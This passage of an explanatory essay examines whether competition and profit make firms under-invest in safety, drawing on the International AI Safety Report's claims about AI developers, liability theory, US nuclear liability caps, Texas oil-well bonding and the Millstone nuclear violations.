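# How competition and profit shape safety in energy, biotechnology and AI firms

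## Why competition might make firms spend too little on safety

Safety investment is the money, time or output that a firm gives up to make accidents less likely or less harmful. An electricity company invests in safety when it buys a backup pump or shuts a reactor for a week to inspect a pipe. Economists have argued for decades about whether firms that compete for profit invest enough in safety. The debate has covered airlines, nuclear plants, oil rigs and vaccines, and in recent years AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

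Many people who work on AI governance, the study of how laws and institutions should steer AI, think competition makes firms spend too little on safety. They argue that when a developer holds back a model for another month of testing, it bears the losses from the delay, while most of the benefit of an avoided accident goes to other people. Meanwhile, its rivals go ahead. In their view, each developer therefore tests less than it would without competitors, and less than the public would want. They often cite nuclear power and biotechnology as examples, since a rare accident in either industry can harm far more people than the firm's own customers.

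The argument combines two claims: that a profit-seeking firm spends too little on safety when other people bear the harm, and that competition makes the shortfall larger. The first could be just as true of a monopoly, so the second needs its own evidence.

### The argument in official documents

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) states that, according to theory and empirical studies, firms "tend to under-invest in safety measures" in highly competitive markets with three features: high fixed costs (what a firm pays once, however much it sells), low marginal costs (what it pays to serve one more customer) and strong network effects (the product becomes more valuable as more people use it). The report is a synthesis of research by 96 experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European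 Union and the OECD.

AI appears to be what economists call a "winner takes all" market. Bengio put the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at an estimated $40 million, and the cost of answering a query at a few cents. The developer with the best model can therefore serve a very large market cheaply, which leaves little for whoever comes second. Social media developed in a similar way because people joined the platforms where their friends already were, and newer networks struggled to reach a useful size. An AI developer has a strong reason to skip some tests if doing so could put it in the lead.

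Bengio conceded that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. The argument that competition might make AI firms spend too little on safety therefore has to rest on theory and on evidence from other industries.

### What the cited studies found

Bengio cited four works for the sentence about under-investment. They cover labour standards, pollution standards, digital platforms and the sharing of intellectual property. None of them measures what firms spend on safety, and the most rigorous found no race to the bottom. The concrete example came from an article on airlines.

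Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, studied labour standards by testing whether a country weakens union rights after its export competitors weaken theirs. They gave more weight to competitors that exported more and whose exports were more similar to the country's own. They also looked specifically at cases where competitors' practices had got worse, because the race-to-the-bottom theory predicts that countries copy each other downwards and makes no prediction about improvements. A race to the bottom would produce a clearly positive coefficient on competitors' practices. The coefficient was 0.004 (standard error 0.025) in the data for 1985–2002 and −0.025 (standard error 0.060) in the data for 1994–2010, so neither differs detectably from zero.

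Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi attribute earlier findings of a race to cruder measures of who competes with whom. One of their alternative models, which used very broad product categories, gave a weakly significant positive result, but they discount it because such categories treat countries that mostly sell different things as competitors. They also looked for "regulatory chill", in which competition merely keeps standards from rising, and found no sign of it.

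The study is about governments and union rights, so it isn't evidence that competition is harmless to safety. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi list occupational health and safety, and decisions by individual firms, among the things future research should examine. The citation therefore neither supports nor refutes the sentence it is attached to.

The evidence on pollution standards is similar. In a 1999 article, Gareth Porter contrasts a race to the bottom with the possibility that some countries may be "stuck at the bottom", not lowering their standards but afraid to raise them in case they lose trade. *The Environment and Globalization* (Frankel, 2003), a broader survey, found little statistical evidence that openness to trade undermines national environmental regulation, on average across countries. The gains from trade seemed, if anything, to reduce some kinds of air pollution, such as sulphur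 dioxide.

The other two citations are less relevant. *The economics of platforms* (Demary and Rusche, 2018) analyses how digital platforms make money, why they grow fast and how they gain market power. Its abstract does not mention safety investment. The 2018 article by Marius Niculescu and colleagues is about firms that share intellectual property with rivals on an open technology platform. Both may help explain why a market tips towards one firm, which is only the first half of the argument.

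Airlines deserve serious attention because they are a direct example of firms, competition and accidents. Bengio described how airlines in the early days of commercial aviation had thin profit margins and sometimes cut corners on safety to keep ticket prices competitive. The source for this, Rose's *Fear of Flying?* (1992), reviews economic research on a later period, after the United States deregulated its airlines. Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled fares and routes. Congress then phased out that control, and airlines began to compete hard on price. Many observers expected more crashes. McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* quotes the attorney Paul Stephen Dempsey, who wrote in 1990 that intense price competition had had "a deleterious effect upon carrier safety".

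Rose examined whether airline safety had declined since deregulation and how travellers as a whole had fared. Airline safety fairly clearly had not declined, since US airlines' accident rates kept falling through the 1980s, as they had for decades. Cheaper tickets also led some people to fly instead of drive, and driving is more dangerous over long distances.

This evidence is limited for two reasons. First, better weather forecasting and careful investigation of past crashes were making flying safer throughout, so accident rates might have fallen faster without price competition. Second, Congress deregulated only fares and routes. The Federal Aviation Administration kept its power over maintenance, pilots and aircraft, so we can't tell from the airline record what would have happened under price competition without a safety regulator.

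Among large US airlines, lower profits were associated with more accidents and incidents, particularly at the smaller carriers. This shows that competition made firms spend too little on safety only if competition lowered profits and the level of safety before then was no higher than passengers would have chosen to pay for. Still, several of the mechanisms below would produce a link between weak finances and accidents, and this finding is the best empirical support for the argument among the sources cited.

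In the more careful second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages" against firms that put speed first. For example, a firm that delays for testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Their section on market failures omits the first edition's airline example and studies of labour and pollution standards, and relies mostly on economic theory and formal models of races. They add that governments may also hesitate to slow domestic developers if they think other countries will not do the same. They also note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is limited evidence so far on the long-term effects.

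This is a better statement of the argument, because a theoretical model can support a claim about what competition *may* do.

### How a firm comes to spend too little

The theory contains several mechanisms, and one hypothetical plant can illustrate most of them. Suppose the plant has a 0.1% chance each year of an accident that would do $100bn of damage. A safety measure costing $10m a year would cut that chance to 0.05%. Expected damage would fall by 0.05% of $100bn, or $50m a year, so society would gain five times what the measure costs.

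An **externality** is a cost that falls on people other than the firm that causes it. If the people around the plant bear the damage, the $50m benefit goes to them and does not appear in the firm's accounts. Bengio compared many potential harms from AI to pollution and tobacco in this respect. This mechanism does not depend on competition, because a monopoly that ignores its neighbours' losses would also turn the measure down.

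**The judgment-proof firm.** Making a firm pay for the damage it causes gives it too little reason to spend on safety if the firm is judgment-proof, meaning that its assets are smaller than the harm it could cause. No court can make such a firm pay in full. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Let x be what the firm spends on safety, p(x) the chance of an accident at that spending, H the harm and L the most the firm can lose. The best x for society minimises x + p(x)H, but the firm picks the x that minimises x + p(x)L. When L is smaller than H, an extra dollar of safety saves the firm less than it saves society, so the firm spends too little.

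If the firm that owns the plant has $1bn to lose, the measure saves it an expected $0.5m a year (0.05% of $1bn), so it declines to pay $10m. The measure would pay for itself only if the firm had at least $20bn at stake. This assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm however careful it has been. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes due care owes nothing. If the courts treat the measure as due care, buying it frees the firm from the whole 0.1% risk, and the break-even stake drops to $10bn, which is still too high for the firm with $1bn to buy it.

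Shavell identified two further effects of being judgment-proof. The firm engages in too much of the risky activity because it doesn't bear the full cost, and it has little reason to buy full liability insurance because the premiums would cover losses it could otherwise leave to the victims. A liability cap, a legal limit on what a firm must pay after an accident, puts even a rich firm in the same position. US law sets such caps for nuclear power and offshore oil drilling.

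Competition begins to matter here, though indirectly, because what a firm stands to lose includes its future profits. A monopoly worth $20bn would find the safety measure only just worth buying. If the same industry were split into twenty firms worth $1bn each, none of them would find it worth buying.

Bengio described AI companies on which important parts of the economy might come to depend. Such a company could expect the government to rescue it after a disaster, so it would have less to lose, much as bankruptcy limits what a small firm can lose. The evidence is mixed on whether such protection makes companies take more risk.

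**Safety that buyers cannot observe.** When an accident would hurt the customers themselves, as in a plane crash, they should be willing to pay extra for a safer product. But passengers cannot inspect an engine. If they cannot tell a careful airline from a careless one, they will pay both the same, and the careful one earns nothing extra for being safer. George Akerlof made the general argument in 1970, using used cars as his example, and it applies well to AI. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers know what safety problems came up during development and how their models did in internal tests, but leave much of this undisclosed. The tests are also unreliable, so a developer may not know how safe its own model is.

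Better information about safety would help buyers more than bystanders. Someone who lives downwind of a chemical plant is often not its customer, so they cannot respond to poor safety by refusing to buy from it.

**Price competition** is rivalry in which firms win customers by charging less. If the plant sells 10 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year, the measure adds $1 to the cost of each one. The plant cannot raise its price by $1 to cover this, because its rivals have not bought the measure and buyers see no difference between one firm's electricity and another's. If its yearly profit was $8m, it now makes a loss of $2m. If a rule required every generator to buy the measure, the market price could rise over time to cover the cost, and no firm would be at a disadvantage for buying it.

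A monopoly can more easily afford to spend the $10m on safety, but its managers may prefer to hand the money to shareholders or spend it on something else.

**The race to be first.** In some industries, most of the reward goes to whichever firm finishes first, so delay can be the largest cost of a safety measure. Suppose the first company to finish a product earns $50bn and the others earn almost nothing. If a month of testing lowers a company's chance of finishing first by five percentage points, that month costs it an expected $2.5bn, even if the testers' wages come to a few million. A $10m safety measure that caused no delay would be a minor expense by comparison. Researchers use formal models of AI races to study how the cost of delay changes with the number of rivals and what they know about each other.

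Price competition and winner-takes-all races put pressure on different kinds of safety. An airline short of cash is tempted to put off expensive maintenance, while a well-funded developer with a rival two months behind is tempted to shorten testing. Bengio's 2025 text mixes the two when it uses airlines with thin margins to illustrate a winner-takes-all market.

**Firms near closure have short horizons.** Competition pushes many firms towards closure, which weakens their reason to spend on safety. Safety measures often cost money now and pay off later. Suppose a measure costs $10m once and saves its owner $2m a year. It is worth buying for a firm that expects to be in business for twenty years, but a firm that expects to close in two years would get back only $4m. A firm near closure also has little reason to protect its reputation, and if it takes a gamble that goes wrong, its creditors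 and victims bear most of the loss.

Bengio also argued that firms may systematically spend too little on prevention when the consequences come long after the actions that caused them. Rare accidents also make bad practice look good. If 100 firms skip a measure and each then runs a 1% yearly risk of ruin, about 99 will still be there after a year, with lower costs than competitors that took the measure. A study of successful firms will therefore include many risk-takers. For this effect, Bengio cited Jean Tirole's 1988 textbook on industrial organisation, a work of theory.

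### What pushes firms to spend more

Profit-seeking firms plainly buy some safety beyond what the law requires, which would be hard to explain if these mechanisms were the only influence on their spending.

Liability is the most familiar reason for firms to spend on safety, and it works reasonably well for ordinary accidents. A firm with $1bn at stake has a strong reason to prevent an accident that could lead to a $50m claim, because it would have to pay the claim and could do so. Shavell's problem arises only when the harm exceeds what the firm can pay. Some of the precautions that prevent small accidents, such as training and maintenance, also make large ones less likely, so liability gives the public some protection against catastrophe too. Compulsory insurance can add to this protection if insurers charge careful firms less. Liability is a weaker safeguard for AI. Bengio and colleagues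 think it unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose models, because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and because developers, application builders, deployers and users share the responsibility.

Reputation can deter unsafe conduct that the courts cannot. A developer that releases an unsafe model could lose its users' trust, and Bengio accepted that over the long run this might give developers a stronger reason to invest in safety than the short-term pressures suggest. Reputation has this effect only if customers find out what happened, care about it, and are able to switch to another supplier. Competition helps with the last condition. An unhappy airline passenger can book with another carrier, whereas people who distrust a monopoly's product have to use it or do without. Firms may well compete on safety in a market where buyers can judge it.

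Some accidents damage every firm in an industry, because the public does not distinguish carefully between one reactor operator and another, and regulators tend to tighten the rules for all. Suppose 40 firms own plants like the one above, each has $1bn to lose, and an accident at any of them would ruin them all. If one firm buys the measure, it gains $0.5m and the 40 together gain $20m. No firm buys it alone, because it costs $10m. But if all 40 could bind themselves to buy it, each would pay $10m and gain $20m. The industry therefore has a motive for self-regulation, meaning safety rules that it sets and enforces on its own members. Enforcement is essential, because each firm would do better still if the other 39 paid and it did not.

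Lost output also matters, and writing about AI probably gives it too little attention. A badly maintained plant breaks down more often and earns nothing while it is idle. Suppose the $10m measure halves the chance of the $100bn accident and also prevents outages worth $15m a year. Whether the owner buys it then depends on who bears the cost of an outage.

A merchant generator sells power at market prices, keeps its profits and bears its losses. The measure saves it $15.5m a year, $15m by avoiding outages and $0.5m by avoiding the accident, so it buys the measure. A public commission sets a rate-regulated utility's prices, largely to cover the utility's costs. If the utility can pass 80% of its outage costs on to customers, the measure saves it only $3m from outages and $3.5m in all, so it doesn't buy the measure. The firm under more market pressure makes the safer choice, although it cares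 no more about the neighbours than the utility does.

That result depends on the utility paying for the measure itself. Commissions often let utilities recover the cost of safety equipment from customers as well. If customers cover 80% of the $10m, the utility pays $2m for something worth $3.5m to it, so it buys the measure.

| Who decides | Yearly gain | Yearly cost to them | Buys the measure? |
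|---|---|---|---|
| Society, counting the accident alone | $50m | $10m | Yes |
| Firm with $1bn to lose, no outages prevented | $0.5m | $10m | No |
| Merchant generator, outages prevented | $15.5m | $10m | Yes |
| Utility that passes on 80% of outage costs | $3.5m | $10m | No |
| Utility that also passes on 80% of the measure's cost | $3.5m | $2m | Yes |

The merchant generator's incentive to install the measure can also disappear. Suppose that installing and maintaining it means shutting the plant for a week each year, at $1m a day in lost sales. The cost rises to $17m, which is more than the $15.5m gain, so the merchant generator now refuses. Market pressure favours precautions that keep a plant running and discourages those that require it to stop. Real reactors need both kinds. Around the turn of the century, some American utilities sold their reactors to merchant generators, which were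 fully exposed to both pressures.

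## Limits on accident liability in nuclear power and oil drilling

Since 1957, the US Price-Anderson Act has limited what the owner of a nuclear reactor must pay to the public after an accident. Shavell's theory predicts that owners with such a liability cap will spend too little on safety. This is hard to test with reactor records because severe accidents are rare and the American industry has had a cap since its earliest years, so there is no period without one for comparison. Texas oil wells offer better evidence, because a 2001 law there raised what thousands of small firms stood to lose.

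### Who pays after a nuclear accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to make money available for victims of nuclear accidents and to encourage private companies to enter an industry in which one accident might bring enormous claims. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) explain these aims in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report they drafted for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

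As the first layer of cover, each plant site must carry $500m of private insurance, the most that insurers will sell. A site with one reactor pays about $1.1m a year in premiums, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025). A single pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all the policies.

The second layer comes from the whole industry, and owners pay into it only after an accident. If the damage exceeds $500m, every owner contributes the same amount per reactor, up to about $158m, no matter whose reactor failed. With 95 reactors in the scheme, that could raise about $15bn. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the two layers together at $15.5bn, or $16.3bn if owners also pay a 5% surcharge. Owners pay at most $24.7m per reactor in any one year, so collecting the full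 $158m would take more than six years.

The industry owes nothing above that total. Congress would decide whether to compensate the remaining victims, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

The limits are much lower for reactors under 100 megawatts. Their owners need at most $74m of insurance and do not contribute to the industry's shared pool, the second layer of cover. The federal government covers further damage up to a total of $560m. In 2024, Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act, which sets these limits, for 40 years, so it will cover any reactor that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses before the end of 2065.

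No American accident has yet gone beyond the first layer. The largest payout, about $71m, followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service put the damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan at over $90bn. A similar accident in the United States would have a limit of $47.8bn, because three reactors released radiation at Fukushima and the second layer would apply once for each reactor. Earth Track, a critic of the Act, uses a broader measure, the cost of the clean-up, which the lowest official Japanese estimate puts at more than 15 times the American pool.

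### How equal payments weaken the incentive

In *Preparing for the Improbable* (1987), Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell, economists at Caltech and Stanford, studied how the second layer affects safety investment. At the time, private insurance covered $160m and each owner's payment was limited to $5m per reactor, for a total of about $660m. Congress was considering much larger payments.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC ordered every plant to install new safety systems, including a computer display of key readings for operators, but it set no deadlines. An owner could save money by waiting, because the equipment was expected to get cheaper as other plants adopted it, but waiting also meant running the reactor for longer at a higher risk of an accident. In a model of this decision, each owner picks the installation date that maximises the present value of its investment.

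In the base case, with a $5m payment, the owner of an average plant installs the system 3.81 years after the order. Raising the payment to $105m shortens the delay by less than five months, to 3.43 years.

The delay is much shorter if owners of safer plants pay less. With a maximum payment of $65m, a 30% discount for owners that have installed the system cuts the delay from 3.58 years to 1.65.

| Maximum payment per reactor | Delay if all owners pay equally | Delay if the system earns a 30% discount |
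|---|---|---|
| $5m | 3.81 years | 3.64 years |
| $65m | 3.58 years | 1.65 years |
| $105m | 3.43 years | 0.54 years |

A rough calculation, simpler than the model, shows why the discount matters so much. If each of 100 reactors has a 0.03% chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of an accident somewhere in the industry is about 3%. An owner who must pay $65m whenever one happens therefore expects to pay $1.95m a year. The safety system lowers the risk at the owner's reactor by a tenth, or 0.003 percentage points, which reduces the expected payment by only about $2,000 a year. Almost all of the expected payment comes from risks at the other 99 reactors, which the owner can't control. But a 30% discount applies wherever the accident happens, so it saves the owner about $585,000 a year.

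Dubin and Rothwell therefore wanted owners of riskier reactors to pay more. A Senate bill from James McClure and Alan Simpson would have let the NRC set lower payments for less hazardous plants, but it failed because of its liability limits. Owners still pay equal shares. If the model is right, the increase from $5m to $158m has done far more for victims than for safety. The private insurance in the first layer rewards safer plants slightly. In 1987, a good record could cut the average premium of $800,000 by at most 20%, or $160,000 a year.

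The exact delays depend on the numbers that Dubin and Rothwell chose:

- The yearly chance of an accident is 0.03% without the system and 0.027% with it.
- The system costs $17m at first, and half of that cost falls by 10% a year.
- State regulators let the owner add 90% of the investment to the assets on which it earns a return from customers.
- After an accident at its own plant, the owner loses about $100m a year on replacement power, because customers pay the other 80% of the bill.
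- The owner cannot pass its second-layer payments on to customers, and any serious accident triggers the maximum payment.
- The real discount rate is 3%.

Dubin and Rothwell also assumed that owners weigh small changes in risk against small changes in cost. Peter Huber and Donnamarie McCarthy had argued in 1986 that engineers and financial analysts cannot make such fine calculations. Dubin and Rothwell replied that executives behave rationally whether or not they can explain their reasons. That reply is easier to accept for the discount than for the equal payments, since it's hard to imagine an executive acting on an expected saving of $2,000 a year.

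Dubin and Rothwell found that plants with more breakdowns and operating errors installed the computer displays sooner, as the model predicts for plants with a higher risk of accidents. But Horst (2006) notes in *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, a doctoral dissertation, that they did not find earlier installation at plants in densely populated areas. One would expect this under a liability cap, because owners lose output when a plant breaks down, but having more neighbours doesn't increase what they owe once damage passes the cap. However, failing to find an effect is weak evidence, and other differences between urban and rural plants could have hidden one.

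Accidents can also cause owners large losses on their own sites. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost an estimated $1bn, about fourteen times what insurers paid for claims and litigation. The liability cap doesn't change the incentive to avoid these on-site losses, so it matters most for precautions against the rare accidents whose damage spreads far beyond the plant.

### What the cap is worth to reactor owners

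Economists have tried to estimate how much more owners would pay for insurance without the cap, and they call the difference an implicit subsidy. Some defenders of the Act deny that a subsidy exists, because the government has never had to pay for an accident above the limit. The economist Anthony Heyes replied in the magazine Regulation (2002) that if the government paid for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed.

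No insurer sells cover for damage above the liability cap, so Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price‐Anderson Liability Limit*, inferred its price from two figures. Reactor owners paid about $400,000 a year for their first $160m of cover, of which $280,000 represented expected claims. The NRC put the chance of a worst-case accident, with $10bn of damage, at 0.8 in a million per reactor-year. Dubin and Rothwell used these figures to fit a curve f(D), the probability density of an accident with damage D. The subsidy is the expected damage above the cap, calculated as the integral of (D − cap) × f(D) over all D greater than the cap. They estimated it at $60m per reactor-year under the original cap of $560m, and $21m after Congress raised the cap to about $7bn in 1988.

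Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) showed that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts as covering only accidents with less than $160m of damage. Insurers in fact pay for the first $160m of damage from any accident, however large. Correcting this error reduced the estimates to $13.3m and $2.3m.

Horst then found that both pairs of economists had left a term out of the formula for the curve. Restoring it cut the subsidy to just $33,000 per reactor-year before 1988 and $3,000 afterwards. But the corrected curve also implied that each reactor had a 6.84% chance per year of an accident causing significant damage off the site. For 100 reactors, that would mean about seven such accidents a year, which is obviously wrong. Horst therefore built another version with a much lower accident rate and a worst case of $500bn, and the subsidy rose back to several million dollars.

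| Estimate, per reactor-year | Before 1988 | After 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $60m | $21m |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $13.3m | $2.3m |
| Horst, same method with the missing term | $33,000 | $3,000 |
| Horst, lower accident rate and $500bn worst case | $5.1m | $3.4m (2003 rules) |

Official estimates vary just as widely. NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, cites a 1975 General Accounting Office estimate of at most $403,000 per reactor, in 2001 dollars. It also cites a later Energy Information Administration estimate of $3.05bn a year for the whole industry, or roughly $30m per reactor.

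Most of the uncertainty about the size of the subsidy comes from the worst case, about which nobody has good data. Heyes and Liston-Heyes showed this for Canada in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000). They fixed the chance of a worst-case accident at one in a million and raised the assumed damage from C$1bn to C$100bn. The estimated subsidy rose from C$0.67m to C$164m per reactor-year. All the damage figures were within the range of published expert opinion.

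Heyes later warned readers against relying on his estimates. The method assumes that insurers know the true risk and have priced it correctly, but he thought insurers, owners and regulators were equally ignorant of it. His guess for the subsidy ran from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, a range too wide for us to judge how strongly the cap affects safety.

Horst made the more basic objection that these studies compare the cap with a world in which owners pay for all the damage they cause. Without the Act, an owner facing a $100bn claim would go bankrupt and pay only what it was worth. The cap therefore saves the owner the difference between the cap and the firm's value, which may be far less than the difference between the cap and $100bn. This makes the subsidy smaller than critics suppose, but removing the cap would still leave neighbours without full compensation, because the owner could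 not pay the whole claim.

### The defence of the cap

Defenders of the Act say that it guarantees victims compensation, within known limits, that they could not count on under ordinary law. Owners give up most of their legal defences after a serious release of radiation, so victims need not prove that anyone was careless. A shared pool can also be larger than any one owner's wealth. In a 2002 article quoted in Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, Rothwell argued that the public gets more under Price-Anderson because an ordinary hazardous business buys what insurance it can and goes bankrupt when claims exceed what it can pay. This seems right about compensation. But in Dubin and Rothwell's model the shared pool also weakens the incentive for safety, so the design that best compensates victims may do less to prevent accidents. Basing each owner's payments on its risk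 would ease that conflict without shrinking the pool.

The industry says it couldn't build reactors without the cap. In 1994, a vice-president of New Brunswick Power called Canada's cap a condition of the company's decision to build its Point Lepreau station. Investors still worry about liability. In July 2026, a $40bn plan to build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama with Japanese money ran into trouble because the Japanese side feared that its lenders might have to pay for a meltdown, according to nuclear-news's summary of a *Financial Times* report. American officials had promised only verbally that the lenders would owe nothing.

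Heyes accepted that investors might stay away without a liability cap, but did not think this was a reason to keep it, because an activity that nobody would pay for at its full cost may not be worth having. He thought the argument for protecting an infant industry made sense in the 1950s but much less sense in 2002. If the government wants nuclear power for other reasons, he suggested, it could give the industry cash, which would leave owners with their full incentive to avoid accidents.

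A regulator can also make up for weak liability by ordering owners to spend more on safety. In Horst's model, owners with a low liability cap can even spend more on safety than owners with a high one, because the cap keeps them in business and the regulator makes them put the savings into safety. This works only if the regulator knows what to demand and can check that owners do it. Ralph Winter, a Canadian economist, testified in a lawsuit over his country's cap that the utility Ontario Hydro still had discretion over safety and looked for ways to avoid safety costs. He was confident that the cap made an accident more likely, but said that nobody could quantify the effect.

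### What happened when Texas oil firms had to carry cover

An oil well abandoned without being plugged can leak brine and methane and contaminate drinking water. Plugging one can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and a small firm can avoid paying by going bankrupt and leaving the well to the state. The industry calls such wells orphan wells. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) examines what happened when Texas made it harder for firms to avoid paying.

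Many of these firms were too small to pay for the damage they could cause. The smallest fifth of Texas producers each earned less than about $27,000 a year, according to the online appendix to Boomhower's study. He estimated the damage from one orphan well at roughly $120,000, mostly from the risk to groundwater, though he warned that this estimate rested on many strong assumptions.

In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring all oil and gas producers to carry bonds or similar cover. Under a surety bond, an insurer promises to pay the state if the firm fails to clean up. Insurers set the premium according to the firm's finances and safety record (*Risky business*, American Economic Association, 2019). A careless firm therefore paid more than a careful one, much as Dubin and Rothwell had wanted for reactors.

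The rule took effect in March 2002, but each firm had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, and firms could not change them. Firms with different renewal months had similar output and operated similar numbers of leases. For a year, some Texas producers had to carry cover while similar firms did not yet, so Boomhower could compare their output in the same month, when both faced the same oil price.

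Many small firms went out of business when the rule took effect. Among firms that had been producing since before 1997, 14.9% closed that year, compared with 9.2% the year before and 5.5% the year after. The share rose from 16.5% to 28.3% among the smallest fifth of firms, but barely changed among the largest fifth, from 7.0% to 7.1%.

Output fell by much less. The smallest 80% of firms produced about 5% less once the rule applied to them, and Boomhower found no measurable drop when firms renewed their licences in the years before and after. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, which took over many of the good leases. Some high-cost production stopped, and he suggests that its cost to society may have exceeded its benefit.

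After the rule took full effect, departing firms left behind about three orphan wells a month, down from about 16 before the rule. Violations of water-protection and well-plugging rules fell by about a quarter per lease, and blowouts, in which a driller loses control of a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig. The violations fell among small firms but did not change meaningfully among large ones.

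The evidence for the fall in violations and blowouts is weaker than the evidence on output. Boomhower dated those changes from June 2001, when the law passed, although no firm had to comply until the following March. Firms may have prepared early, or something else could have changed that summer. He checked every other rule the Texas regulator introduced in 2001 and 2002, and most were procedural. A difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change over the same period in Louisiana, where the law didn't apply, still gave a 51% fall in blowouts. The blowout records were too patchy to match reliably to firms, so he couldn't tell whether small producers were responsible.

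Boomhower observed how firms responded to a larger bill, which Dubin and Rothwell had to assume. In Texas, small firms changed a lot, while large firms, which could already pay for their accidents, hardly reacted. Shavell's theory predicts this difference, which would be hard to explain if the law had simply made everyone more careful.

The Texas study also shows how liability affects competition between firms, which a model with a fixed set of reactor owners can't show. In Boomhower's theory, a firm that can avoid paying for the damage it causes has lower expected costs, so it can outbid a more responsible rival for the right to drill. Competition then gives some wells to the firms least able to pay for an accident. Leases moved to larger firms after 2002, which fits this theory. Part of the environmental gain came from careless firms leaving the industry rather than becoming more careful.

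Compulsory cover may also have driven out some safe Texas firms that could not afford the premium. By 2003, supporters of a bill to relax the state's rules were complaining that many small producers could not find bonds at a reasonable price, according to the House Research Organization, which analyses bills for the Texas House.

The Texas approach would be harder to apply to reactors. Texas insurers could judge a driller on its own record, and the harm from one well was small enough for them to cover. Nobody has comparable experience of reactor meltdowns, and private insurers cover at most $500m per site. The Texas case is good evidence that firms take more care when they have more to lose, but it does not show that an insurance market could handle a $100bn accident.

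Even for oil wells, the bonds that firms must post are often too small. The Pulitzer Center (2021) reported that bonds paid for only a sixth of clean-up costs in Texas in 2015. Firms can also delay paying for clean-up by keeping an old well barely producing, as landowners describe in Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). On federal land, an operator can cover all of its wells in a state with a single bond. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026) gives the minimum as $500,000, though operators that have broken the rules before may have to post more. Texas records suggest that cleaning up a well costs about $50,000, so the minimum bond would pay for about ten wells.

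## US nuclear plants exposed to electricity markets

From the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition. Critics feared that reactor owners would save money on safety once they had to sell power at market prices. Some of the best evidence for the critics is the record of a New England utility that began cutting costs years before competition arrived. Utilities then sold almost half of the country's reactors to merchant generators. Those sales are a much larger test, and they provide evidence against the critics.

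### Northeast Utilities cuts its costs

Northeast Utilities generated and distributed electricity in southern New England. Its nuclear plants included three reactors at Millstone, on the Connecticut coast, and one at Haddam Neck. In the mid-1980s its managers set out to produce power more cheaply than anyone else in the region, a strategy that management consultants then favoured. *The Strategic Destruction of Northeast Utilities*, a 2001 Yale School of Management study by MacAvoy and Rosenthal, describes how the managers kept to this strategy for a decade despite resistance from employees, regulators and the public.

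The company was still a rate-regulated utility, but it expected to face competitors soon. Its executives also had a personal reason to save money. Their short-term pay depended on the company's income, as the finance professor Richard Bower pointed out in a comment on MacAvoy and Rosenthal's later book. The executives cut spending on nuclear operation and maintenance, while the safety rules stayed the same.

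The cuts met many of the managers' targets, but repairs piled up. NRC inspectors spent more than a year at Millstone from October 1995, and the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997) lists what they found. The company's own auditors had identified many of the defects, but managers had responded slowly or not at all. In one case, the auditors warned that the procedure for handling faulty equipment included nothing to ensure timely repairs, and the company did not act on the warning for a long time.

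Some of the defects affected equipment that operators would need in an accident. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required reactors to have hydrogen monitors working within 30 minutes of the start of emergency cooling, because hydrogen can explode. New steam generators at Millstone's Unit 2 raised the pressure an accident would produce inside the containment building, so the monitors could not have started for 24 hours. A temporary change to a cooling-water tank at the same reactor included ropes and hoists that were not in the approved design. Engineers had used the wrong bolt dimensions when they checked whether it would survive an earthquake.

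The company knew that its staff were afraid to report problems. Its managers recognised many of the underlying troubles by August 1991, and three later internal reports described distrust between employees and management. Between 1993 and 1996, the NRC fined the company three times for discriminating against employees who had raised concerns.

In August 1995, a citizens' group and George Galatis, an engineer at the company, petitioned the NRC about how Millstone handled used fuel. Taylor (1996), in *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1*, told the NRC's commissioners about the petition and the staff's response. Unit 1 shut down in November 1995, and the other two reactors followed early in 1996. The NRC then barred any of them from restarting without its specific permission. It ordered the company to hire independent experts to check its repairs, and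 to show that employees could report safety problems without fear of retaliation.

Unit 3 did not produce power again until July 1998, according to the NRC (1999). Unit 2 got permission to restart in April 1999, and Unit 1 never reopened. Later that year, two of the company's subsidiaries pleaded guilty to 25 felony counts and the company agreed to pay $10m, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The company admitted faking the qualifications of 19 applicants for reactor operator licences, according to Providence Business News' *Northeast Utilities admits violations, promises reforms*. Other counts concerned pollution of Long Island Sound.

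### Whether the savings were worth it

In December 1997, the NRC (1997) proposed fines of $2.1m for the violations at Millstone, the largest civil penalty in its history. The fines were small for the owner of a large nuclear plant. Units 2 and 3 could together produce 2,023 megawatts, so at full output and $30 per megawatt-hour they would have earned that much in revenue in about a day and a half.

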